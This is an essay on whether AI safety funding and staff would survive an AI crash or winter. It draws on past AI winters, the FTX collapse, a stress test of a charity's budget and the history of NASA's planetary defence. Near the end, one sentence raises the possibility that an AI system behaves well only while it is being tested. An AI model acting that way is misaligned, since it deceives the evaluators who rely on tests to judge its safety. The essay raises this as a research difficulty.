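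Researchers whose work no longer sounded fashionable benefited from calling it something else. Neural network researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition, and companies sold rules like those in expert systems as "business logic". At IBM, a group that had studied speech since the 1970s never considered its work AI. It trained statistical models on huge amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust case. By about 1992, similar methods had replaced handwritten rules in most research on parsing language.

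In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a small programme, led by Hinton, that brought the scattered neural-network researchers together. The programme, called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year and paid mainly for meetings, student training and time to do research. Even at $500,000 a year, its first eight years would have cost $4 million, or 0.4% of what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing. This comparison understates the full cost of the research, because universities paid the professors and other public funders paid for much of the work.

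In 2012, Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. It made errors on about 15% of the images, against 26% for the next best entry. They trained it on more than a million labelled photographs, most of which people had posted online, using two graphics cards made for video games. Their persistence mattered, but they also had to wait for hardware from the games industry and photographs from the internet.

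This success is easy to overgeneralize, because the same kinds of protection also kept bad ideas alive, and nobody could reliably tell them from the good ones at the time. Douglas Lenat worked for four decades on Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as rules. It grew to 30 million rules without coming near general intelligence. Artificial life, which studied programs that copied themselves and evolved, attracted much interest in the early 1990s and then faded.

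History gives some support to people who would use a stall to develop new theory, because the winter gave new ideas more room. Haigh thinks AI became more varied after the crash because researchers lost faith in the dominant approach. Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities, which he published as a book in 1988, moved into the mainstream within a few years. There is less evidence that the winter produced new ideas, since Pearl had begun his work during the boom and backpropagation also dates from then.

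### The few people who worried about AI

Hardly anyone in either winter worked full-time on the danger of superhuman AI. The statistician I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1965, in an essay arguing that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" soon. Cuts to AI funding did not threaten his job, because he taught statistics in Virginia. By the late 1990s he suspected such a machine would lead to human extinction instead.

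Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation. In a 1976 book he argued that people should not hand some decisions to computers even if computers could make them. He too had a permanent post, and he stayed at MIT until he retired.

The 1984 panel briefly discussed the public's fears. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, told the researchers that people were afraid of losing their jobs, their privacy and control over their lives. He thought AI researchers should take responsibility for such effects, as physicists did for arms control. But the panel had met to discuss inflated expectations, and the speakers who followed him, Schank and Ohlander, returned to research and money.

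Some computer scientists organised against military uses of AI. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began in California in the early 1980s, criticised Strategic Computing for trusting unreliable machines with decisions in war. The group closed in 2013, about twenty years after the programme ended. Members' dues and donations supported it, so cuts to AI research did not reduce its income.

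In 1993, with the second winter well under way, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2000, private donors helped start the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI. It was one of the first organisations to work on the problem full-time, 35 years after Good's essay.

The idea therefore survived both winters, because a few professors and writers could keep it alive with almost no money. During those years it lacked a supply of students and any AI systems worth testing. These cases are weak evidence of how a professional field would cope with a winter, because there were no jobs in AI safety to lose.

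### How 2026 differs

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to its funders. A few laboratories did most of the work, their computers were expensive, and they had no products that might attract other sponsors. The third reason no longer holds. More than a billion people use AI, and Todd counted $100 billion in yearly revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. That is more than 50 times the usual estimate for the Lisp machine industry at its peak, even after adjusting for inflation.

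No single committee report could now cut AI funding the way ALPAC's cut funding for machine translation, because most of the money comes from many private investors and customers. They can still lose confidence together. The closer precedent is the late 1980s, when customers as well as governments stopped paying. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also began as academic prototypes and depended on start-ups to sell them. Databases thrived because companies of every kind found them useful, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. AI's large revenues make it look more like databases, but companies that have not yet profited from AI could still cut their spending.

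AI safety research is still more vulnerable to funding cuts than AI research as a whole. A few donors and the AI companies pay for much of it, so a change of mind by one of them could matter as much as Lighthill's report did in Britain. Officials may also fail to distinguish safety research from other AI work. The ALPAC report criticised machine translation, and in the same volume Pierce asked for more money for computational linguistics, but the criticism had far more effect. Officials who became disillusioned with AI might likewise see little reason to pay for making it safe.

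The history of neural networks is less reassuring for the companies that build today's leading models, because those models cost so much to train. Hinton's group could compete in 2012 with two graphics cards, but a professor's grant could not pay for training a leading model in 2026. If investors withdrew, work at the frontier could slow sharply even if many researchers remained committed. Smaller projects would be better off than in the 1990s, because anyone with suitable hardware could keep using the open-weight models that companies had already released.

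Public attention would probably last longer too. After the second winter, AI largely dropped out of public discussion, and by 2010 books mentioned it less than a third as often as at the peak. Few people had used an expert system, so few noticed when companies stopped selling them. If progress stopped in 2027, hundreds of millions of people would still use AI and have their own reasons to care how companies and governments controlled it.

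## Whether safety funding and staff would survive a downturn

Universities kept paying neural-network researchers through the second AI winter. Most people in AI safety have no such protection, because they work for charities that depend on donations or for AI companies that depend on investors and customers. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's size, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them in technical research. The number is probably higher now, because funding has more than tripled since then.

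### Who pays in 2026

The best overview is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders and was last updated on 1 November. (Manifund runs a donation platform and is one of the 13.)

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409 million | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna |
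| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | not published | $100 million | More than a dozen donors, none of them from major AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz |
| Eight others | $62 million | $238 million | Various |
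| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion | |

The totals are rough because they count some money twice and include some gifts to other causes. Coefficient Giving's own figures are narrower but show the same growth. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), it reported commitments to technical safety, security and building the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026.

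In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an animal welfare charity director says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. This is only partly true of AI safety. Coefficient's share of the total fell from 72% to 54%, but Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and about $5 million for a new fund called Lightcone Commons. A charity supported by all three can therefore still depend largely on him. FAR.AI, a safety research group, announced more than $30 million in commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but its main supporters include Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both now distribute Moskovitz's money.

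The table leaves out government institutes and the companies' own safety teams. Even government programmes can depend on AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. A company's own safety team is more directly exposed to a downturn because it brings in little revenue. In early 2023, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team while cutting 10,000 jobs, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

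### Gifts that depend on one share price

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its charitable commitments could eventually be far larger than everything in the table. They consist of a Public Benefit Fund that holds 5% of the company, shares that employees have pledged, and company matches of up to three shares for each one pledged. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports an estimate of $156 billion for all three at $95 a share, and calculates that the total is about $136 billion at $83. The shares first traded at $111.50. Five days later they were below $83 in early trading, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

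Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. Less than a month later, the listing price put the value of the same pledge at $112 billion. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

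If the shares fell 70% from $83, the $136 billion would shrink to about $41 billion. That is still 22 times what the funders in the table expect to give in 2026, but nobody has promised it to AI safety. Charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund may pay some groups of people directly.

The money is also slow to arrive. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. If AI shares crashed this winter, charities that had hired staff in expectation of these gifts would need the money before anyone could give it. The danger can also be hard to see in market-wide figures. On 23 November, the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic's shares fell.

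### Todd's warning and Bouchard's reply

In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, Todd (2024) expects a crash to reduce public sympathy for the field and explains why donations could fall at the same time. Many donors hold AI shares, and their other investments would probably fall in the same months, so their capital might halve. Charities would then have to look for new donors just when the cause looked foolish. Spending cuts would hurt morale, which could lead to public quarrels and more bad press. Option prices in 2024 implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would lose more than half their value within a year.

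Todd's one consolation is that a crash might come with slower AI progress and so less immediate danger. This helps only if progress really has slowed.

Bouchard predicted in December 2025 that a burst bubble would not dry up the movement's funding, but gave no figures. The growth since then partly supports this prediction. If every funder in the table gave 70% less than it expects to give in 2026, the total would be about $560 million. These funders gave almost exactly that much in 2025, so the field could survive on it.

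Organisations that grew in 2026 would have a much harder time, because a return to 2025 funding levels would force them to lay off people they had just hired. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and makes small grants, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year.

### The collapse of FTX

The field has suddenly lost a major donor once. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund with the goal of giving away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes. Roughly $30 million of Bankman-Fried's grants went to AI safety, and his companies invested $500 million in Anthropic.

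The fund's entire staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees lost money that the fund had promised but not paid, and some had already left jobs or hired people because of those promises. Others risked having to return money they had already received, because in the United States lawyers for a bankrupt company can try to recover payments made up to two years before it failed, and sometimes earlier ones.

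After FTX went bankrupt, Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay all $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center returned a $1.25 million grant, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers investigated $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. A charity could therefore owe grant money it had already spent. An ordinary fall in share prices would not create such debts, because donors can't demand old gifts back just because they have become poorer.

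Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, and it invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply. But shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had lost about three-quarters of their value since 2021, which left Open Philanthropy's main donors poorer. It paused most new grants for long-term causes until January 2023, then resumed with stricter standards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $33 million in 2023, about as much as Bankman-Fried had given to AI safety, though it had already been giving before the collapse.

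It is unclear how many people lost their jobs or left the field. McAleese's estimates put the field at about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, so any losses were small compared with later growth. Meta's shares passed their old peak in January 2024, and Coefficient's $168 million that year was more than five times what Bankman-Fried had given to AI safety. Total funding recovered within about two years.

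An AI crash could easily be worse for the field than FTX's collapse was. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX went bankrupt, and for the next few years public interest in AI and the value of AI companies rose quickly. In a downturn, both would be falling. Todd guessed in 2024 that an AI crash would squeeze the field less than 2023 had, but that was before AI wealth funded so much of the field's growth.

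### A stress test

A hypothetical research charity spends $1 million a month. It gets 60% of its income from AI-linked donors, 20% from other donors and 20% from government. AI shares then fall 70%, and the AI-linked donors immediately cut their gifts by 70%. The other donors have also lost money and give 25% less, while the government grant continues.

| Monthly income from | Before the crash | After the crash |
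|---|---|---|
| AI-linked donors | $600,000 | $180,000 |
| Other donors | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Government | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $530,000 |

The charity now loses $470,000 a month. The next table shows how many months its money would last if it held one month's spending in cash, six months' spending in cash, or a six-month reserve it had invested in AI shares that are now worth $1.8 million.

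| What happens | One month's cash | Six months' cash | Six months' reserve in AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays the same | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| The charity cuts spending by 30% after three months | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| AI-linked gifts stop completely, and it makes the same cut | 1.5 | 15 | 3 |

The charity closes before its cuts take effect if it has no reserve, but with six months' cash the same cuts keep it open for two and a half years, longer than the funding squeeze after FTX collapsed. No ordinary reserve would last through an AI winter, since the shortest earlier funding gap lasted eight years. To survive eight years, the charity would have to cut its spending by 47%, and the reserve would give it time to choose which work to keep.

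The third row matters because donors may change their minds as well as lose money. The test also makes government funding look safer than it may be, because a one-year grant could end during the second year of the downturn, and officials might have lost interest by then.

### What a reserve costs

Money held in reserve can't pay for urgent work. A reserve covering six months' spending for every group these funders support would need roughly $900 million, and much of it would have done no good if transformative AI arrived in 2027. Coefficient adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

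Whether a donor should give now or save her money for a crash depends on how soon she expects transformative AI. Suppose she can wait two years and sees a 15% chance of a crash in that time. Suppose also that her saved money becomes useless if transformative AI arrives first, and does as much good as it would today if neither happens. With a 50% chance of transformative AI within the two years, she should wait only if a dollar would do at least 4.3 times as much good after a crash as it does today. With a 20% chance, it would need to do at least 2.3 times as much.

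How much more good a dollar would do after funding falls depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed for research effort, a 70% fall in funding makes the next dollar 3.3 times as valuable. On that assumption, the first donor should give now and the second should wait. Giving now and waiting would be equally good for someone who put the chance of transformative AI at 35%.

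This calculation gives all reserves the same value, but the first few months' worth is much more valuable because it lets a charity shrink instead of closing. Even someone who expects transformative AI soon has reason to fund those first months, since a crash in 2027 could close a useful group before it finished its work.

Part of the money would go unspent anyway, because there are too few grantmakers. About 140 full-time staff handle all the giving in Manifund's table. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, estimates that one new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without such hires the money usually stays in an account. A funder short of staff could instead fund its best grantees for longer, which takes little extra work.

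Coefficient already makes some multi-year grants, including a two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and a three-year grant of $68 million to Epoch AI. Such grants protect the charity best if the funder pays up front, because promised money is much less safe than money already received, as FTX's grantees learned.

**An endowment** could last through an entire AI winter, but it ties up far more money. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, the invented charity would need $300 million to cover its full budget permanently. Endowing all the giving expected in 2026 would take about $46 billion, a third of the value of Anthropic's charitable commitments at the listing price. Endowments make little sense for research on current models, but more for a few small groups whose work is cheap but takes decades, such as Kosoy's.

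### Selling or insuring AI shares

Donors could instead reduce the risk by selling some of their AI shares, but Todd worries about what they would lose if transformative AI arrived. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market's value to 50%, their shares would have done ten times as well as the market. A donor who had switched to an index fund would then have a tenth as much to give as one who had kept the AI shares. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers, for example, sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the company was later worth $1.5 trillion.

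But by the same arithmetic, selling AI shares after they have risen gives up less potential gain. If AI companies make up a quarter of the market, they can outperform it by at most a factor of four, even if they become all of it (leaving aside new companies).

Forethought gives funders a reason to sell AI shares even if the shares are likely to do well. AI shares are worth most if transformative AI comes soon, when funders would struggle to spend the money in time, and they may crash in an AI winter, when funders would have years to spend it well. Todd describes the opposite strategy, mission hedging, in which donors hold AI shares so that they have more to give if the danger grows faster. This works best for donors who can spend a sudden gain within months, for example on computing power for safety research. It is poorly suited to slow work, because the gains come when there is little time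 left to use them.

Critics who replied to Todd's post also want donors to sell because owning AI shares gives donors a reason to oppose a pause. Donors who hold the shares in a charitable account don't profit personally, but they would still have more to give away if AI companies prospered. Coefficient has dealt with a small part of this problem by donating its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants don't affect the value of its own holdings.

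Donors can also insure their shares by buying put options, which give them the right to sell at a fixed price. By the standard pricing formula, a one-year option to sell at half the current price costs about 2% of the shares' value, assuming volatility of 60% and interest of 4%. If the shares then fell 70%, a donor with this option would still have half her money instead of 30%. Sellers usually charge more than the formula price for crash protection, and she would have to pay every year. Employees often can't buy these options, because agreements that stop them selling after a listing usually forbid hedging as well.

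### More funders and more employable staff

A wider range of funders helps only if their money comes from different sources. Astralis comes closest to this, since it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and no single donor dominates. But its donors may own ordinary shares that would also fall in a crash. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years, which is steadier than funding decided each year but still depends on one technology investor.

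More funders also mean more applications and more ways for a grant to fail. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its first round with two funders, its organisers admitted that the process caused confusion and delayed decisions. Small funders can close even without a market crash. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but closed in August 2026, partly because its parent organisation made some kinds of grant difficult. Government money depends less on share prices but can be just as short-term. AI Forge, a US government programme for university research on AI safety, offers about $1.5 million for one year.

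People with other job options are easier to keep in the field, because they can leave during a bad year and return when funding improves. But in a downturn, machine-learning engineers would be looking for work while AI companies were cutting jobs. Experience in computer security, statistics or law would be more useful, since banks, hospitals and governments also hire for it. People with that experience are expensive to hire in good years, though, and many may not return after several years in another career.

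## How planetary defence lasted for decades

Planetary defence is the effort to find asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth and to deflect any that will. Its supporters have kept it going for decades even though no major impact has occurred, much as AI safety would have to keep going through a long stall. They also began with little money. From 1998 to 2010, NASA's search for dangerous asteroids cost about $4 million a year, a third of what the charity in the stress test spends.

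### From a joke to an official goal

Most astronomers ignored near-Earth asteroids until the late 20th century, according to *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, NASA, 2022). The first major search began only in 1973.

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists reported that a layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than normal. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The team concluded that an asteroid about 10 km across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight that plants needed. Geologists argued about this for a decade, until researchers identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

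Asteroid researchers still faced what they called the "giggle factor". Even the name of their first big plan, Spaceguard, came from a science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke. At Congress's request, a NASA committee led by the astronomer David Morrison published the *Spaceguard Survey* report in 1992. An asteroid wider than 1 km could ruin harvests around the world, and the report proposed six new telescopes to find most of the near-Earth asteroids above that size within 25 years. The telescopes would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but NASA did not build them.

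Two years later, pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some larger than the Earth. That month, a House committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue the large asteroids. Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, also trace the agency's search programme to the comet. The programme began in 1998, when NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km within ten years.

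Astronomers met that goal about two years late. Dagle writes in *NASA's Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut* that they had located nearly all of these asteroids, about 1,000, by 2010. In 2011 NASA put the share found at 93%.

### A law without money

In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object that size could devastate a region. But Congress set aside no money for the search (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). For most of the next five years, NASA spent less on the search than on travel for staff at its headquarters. In 2007 the agency told Congress that it could not afford a new programme.

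NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. Astronomers had found 24% of these objects by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, according to NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that pace of about two percentage points a year, they would reach 90% around 2048.

These percentages are estimates, because nobody knows exactly how many asteroids there are. Astronomers can search part of the sky and check how many of the asteroids they see are already in the catalogue. If 45 out of 100 are, the catalogue is roughly 45% complete, though astronomers have to correct for asteroids that are hard to see.

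### How the budget grew

The figures below are for US fiscal years and are not adjusted for inflation. Those up to 2019 are from Dreier, the 2023 figure is from the inspector general, and the last two are from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

| Year | Planetary defence budget | What the money was mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Searches with telescopes on the ground |
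| 2012 | $20.4 million | More searches, partly to find an asteroid for astronauts to visit |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | More searches, partly to find a small asteroid to move near the Moon |
| 2019 | $157 million | Building DART, a spacecraft to test deflection |
| 2023 | $135.5 million | Building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope |
| 2026 (request) | $304.2 million | Building NEO Surveyor |
| 2028 (projection) | $81.0 million | Running NEO Surveyor and the ground searches |

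NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016 to manage searches, missions and warnings, and to work with other agencies. In 2014, a single official ran the search programme. In May 2025, after the budget had grown several times over, the office still had only one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and some part-time staff. A 2023 internal study recommended more staff and a more senior director, but NASA had not acted on it by January 2025.

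NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across, on 26 September 2022. Dimorphos posed no danger. NASA chose it because it orbits a larger asteroid, so telescopes on Earth could time its orbit before and after the collision. The collision shortened the orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes, well above the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. Much of the push came from rock that flew off the surface and drove the asteroid the other way, as exhaust drives a rocket. This effect depends on what an asteroid is made of, so the same spacecraft might move another one much less.

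NEO Surveyor will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find dark ones that reflect little light. It can also search closer to the Sun in the sky than telescopes on the ground can. NASA requires it to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years, and hopes to reach 90% in 10 to 12 years. If it launches in June 2028, the latest date NASA has committed to, and takes 12 years to reach 90%, NASA will meet the 2005 target in 2040, 20 years late.

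Part of that delay comes from unsteady funding. The project needed $174.2 million in 2023 and received $90 million. After the resulting replan, its estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion and its launch date moved from 2026 to 2028.

NEO Surveyor's funding has since been more secure. In 2025, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47% but still requested $266.3 million for the mission in the 2026 fiscal year. Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, a House committee has approved at least $283.7 million (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). A Senate proposal would also reject deep cuts to NASA's science (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). But Congress had not settled the final amount by early December,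 and the temporary funding it approved in September lasts only until 11 December.

Construction is well advanced. In October 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the telescope's sunshade, its largest component, was ready. According to *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*, Congress heard at a 2025 hearing that the telescope might launch in late 2027, several months early.

The budget is due to fall by more than three-quarters after NEO Surveyor launches, from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028, almost entirely because construction will have ended. The rest of the budget is due to rise slightly, from $40.8 million to $43.9 million. The inspector general is concerned that NASA has no funded mission to follow the telescope, so engineers with experience of deflecting asteroids may have nothing to build.

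### How astronomers handled false alarms

On 11 March 1998, the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and that a collision was unlikely but possible. The Center was asking for more observations, but many journalists reported that the Earth might be doomed. According to EarthSky, Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then analysed the orbit more thoroughly and found no danger. Within a day, astronomers had also found photographs of the asteroid from 1990, which showed that it would miss by almost a million kilometres.

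The mistake was avoidable, because existing observations were enough to rule out a collision in 2028. NASA asked the astronomers it funded to check alarming results with one another before announcing them. In 1999 the International Astronomical Union began offering voluntary expert reviews within 72 hours.

That year astronomers also adopted the **Torino scale**, which the planetary scientist Richard Binzel had developed. It combines the probability of an impact with the energy it would release to give a rating from 0 (effectively no danger) to 10 (certain global catastrophe). In 2005 the scale's wording became calmer, and levels 2 to 4, which had meant that an event merited "concern", now mean that it merits attention from astronomers.

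The asteroid Apophis reached level 4, the highest rating so far, in December 2004, when astronomers estimated a 2.7% chance that it would hit the Earth in 2029. More observations soon ruled out an impact that year (South Plains Astronomy, *Near-Earth Objects, History and Detection*, 2021).

Under a formal rule, NASA's coordination office now prepares warnings for the White House, Congress and other agencies if an object wider than 10 metres has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025, the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit in December 2032 passed 1%. NASA sent the warnings and, as coordinator of an international network of astronomers, also told the United Nations. "Everything that we've been preparing started happening," Kelly Fast, the acting head of planetary defence, said in The Space Review.

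The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth reached about 3% in February 2025, then fell to almost nothing within a week. That peak was slightly higher than the peak for Apophis, but 2024 YR4 reached only level 3 on the Torino scale, while Apophis reached level 4, because 2024 YR4 is 40 to 90 metres across and Apophis is about 340.

For an asteroid that will miss, it is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 1.3 million km long. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, or 1% of the line, so the chance of impact is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 430,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If the next observations shorten it to 100,000 km and the Earth is off it, the chance drops to zero, though the earlier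 estimates were right given what astronomers knew at the time.

There is no sign that 2024 YR4 damaged support for planetary defence. Members of both parties backed the field at the House hearing three months later, and Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* describes the asteroid as one reason the subject was timely. Research on tornado warnings suggests that false alarms can make people less willing to act, but the public had to do almost nothing in response to this one. Astronomers used more telescope time, officials read some messages, and the question was settled within two months. Many people might have been less forgiving if governments had already evacuated a city or launched a spacecraft.

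### What kept the money coming

**A target in law** is the most obvious explanation for the field's growth, but it helped only after about 15 years, and only because auditors and members of Congress kept returning to it. NASA spent $3.7 million on the search in 2009, four years after Congress set the 140-metre target. The target did make the shortfall clear. In 2020, the inspector general cited it in recommending that NASA ask for enough money to finish the search, and NASA later committed funding to the NEO Surveyor telescope. In 2022, Congress ordered NASA to prioritise the telescope and report every year until NASA had found 90% of the objects covered by the target.

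**Frightening events** mostly produced goals and studies. The comet that hit Jupiter led to the 1998 search, and the Apophis scare came a year before the 2005 law, but neither brought a large budget. In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded above Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people. NASA's search budget doubled the following year, but Dreier notes that the White House had decided on the increase before the explosion.

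**Other people's plans** fit the timing of the funding much better. The White House first asked for a fivefold increase in 2010, when it cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and proposed sending them to an asteroid instead. NASA justified the next doubling by its plan to move a small asteroid close to the Moon, which required finding a suitable one first. Congress began paying for DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory that would manage DART had no other planetary mission coming up.

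NASA dropped the plan to move an asteroid in 2017. Its spending on asteroid searches fell from $43.9 million that year to $35 million in 2018, then rose to $59 million in 2019. By then, planetary defence had its own budget line and a mission under construction. It had kept most of what it gained from the human spaceflight programme, even after that programme changed direction.

Shared instruments also helped during the poorest years. From 1998, the most productive search used telescopes that the US Air Force had developed for tracking satellites. NASA later found 215 near-Earth objects with WISE, a space telescope it had launched in 2009 to study stars and galaxies. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will find many more while doing other astronomy.

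But sharing is harder when a project needs its own instrument. The NEO Surveyor telescope had to compete with missions that promised more scientific discovery, and the inspector general found that planetary defence had been at a disadvantage because many scientists value exploration more than practical work. In 2022, the expert survey that sets priorities for planetary science endorsed planetary defence for the first time. But in its budget request for 2023, NASA had already proposed delaying the telescope by two years, according to *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*.

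**Low cost** is the best explanation for why the search survived before 2010. The search took up about 0.02% of NASA's budget, so cutting it would have freed almost no money. A few million dollars a year was also enough to meet the 1-kilometre goal, because large asteroids are bright and fairly rare, but it was far too little for the 140-metre goal. Low cost cannot explain the search's later growth, and NEO Surveyor has not been cheap or steadily funded.

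Public support was probably necessary but did little by itself. In 2023, six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, but few were likely to change their vote over it. The telescope had lost almost half the money it needed that year.

Planetary defence's years of low funding suggest that a cheap programme can last a long time, but that it grows when it helps a more powerful group get something that group already wants. This is only one case, and other small programmes with the same advantages may have disappeared.

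### Where AI is different

Scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth by studying craters and counting the asteroids they see in space. An object of at least 140 metres hits about once every 20,000 years. NASA is likely to miss its target by 20 years, and the chance of such an impact during that delay is about 1 in 1,000, even if astronomers find nothing in the meantime. Planetary defence could survive underfunding partly because the delay was unlikely to hurt anyone.

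If NEO Surveyor meets its goal in 2040, NASA will have taken 35 years to do what Congress asked. AI safety may not have that long. Even Ord, who expects transformative AI later than most forecasters in the field, thinks it is more likely than not to arrive in well under 35 years. A safety programme could last for decades and still fail if it stayed too small to finish its work.

Warnings about asteroids are also easier to settle than warnings about AI. Because gravity is well understood, a few more observations can usually show whether an asteroid will miss, and astronomers who disagree can check one another's calculations. More evidence about AI has moved forecasts in both directions without settling the question. A warning system for AI could copy the asteroid rules by deciding in advance who checks a result and who hears about it, but it could not promise an answer within weeks.

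Nobody makes money from letting asteroids hit the Earth, and the companies involved in planetary defence earn money from preventing it. SpaceX, for example, has a contract worth about $100 million to launch NEO Surveyor and provide related services. Lobbying by these companies helps the field. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from the technology that safety researchers worry about, and some have lobbied against state rules. They also pay for part of the safety research. A false alarm about AI could lose them customers or delay a product, so they have more reason to publicise the error than anyone had after asteroid 2024 YR4.

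The hardest advantage for AI safety to copy is that astronomers can measure how much danger remains. They can estimate how many asteroids there are to find, so each one they catalogue and show will miss Earth for the next century leaves one fewer to check. AI researchers can count the models they have tested or the flaws they have fixed, but nobody knows how many dangerous flaws are left, and each new model may add more. An AI system might also behave well only while people are testing it, a problem astronomers don't face when they track asteroids.

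A count can still be useful if it measures work done rather than safety. Congress could require outside testing of 90% of the most capable models before release, and auditors could check each year whether this happened. Any shortfall would then be public, like the one in asteroid detection that eventually helped secure funding for NEO Surveyor. But a company could meet the target with weak tests, and officials might then believe the danger had fallen by 90%.

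## How climate science lasted for decades

Climate science faced opponents that planetary defence never had, because some of the world's largest companies profit from selling fossil fuels. Climate researchers also had to warn about harm that was decades away, and to keep warning through years when the surface hardly seemed to warm. Their field grew from Charles Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, and later gained an estimate of warming that most experts could accept and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports every few years.

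### Keeling's carbon dioxide record

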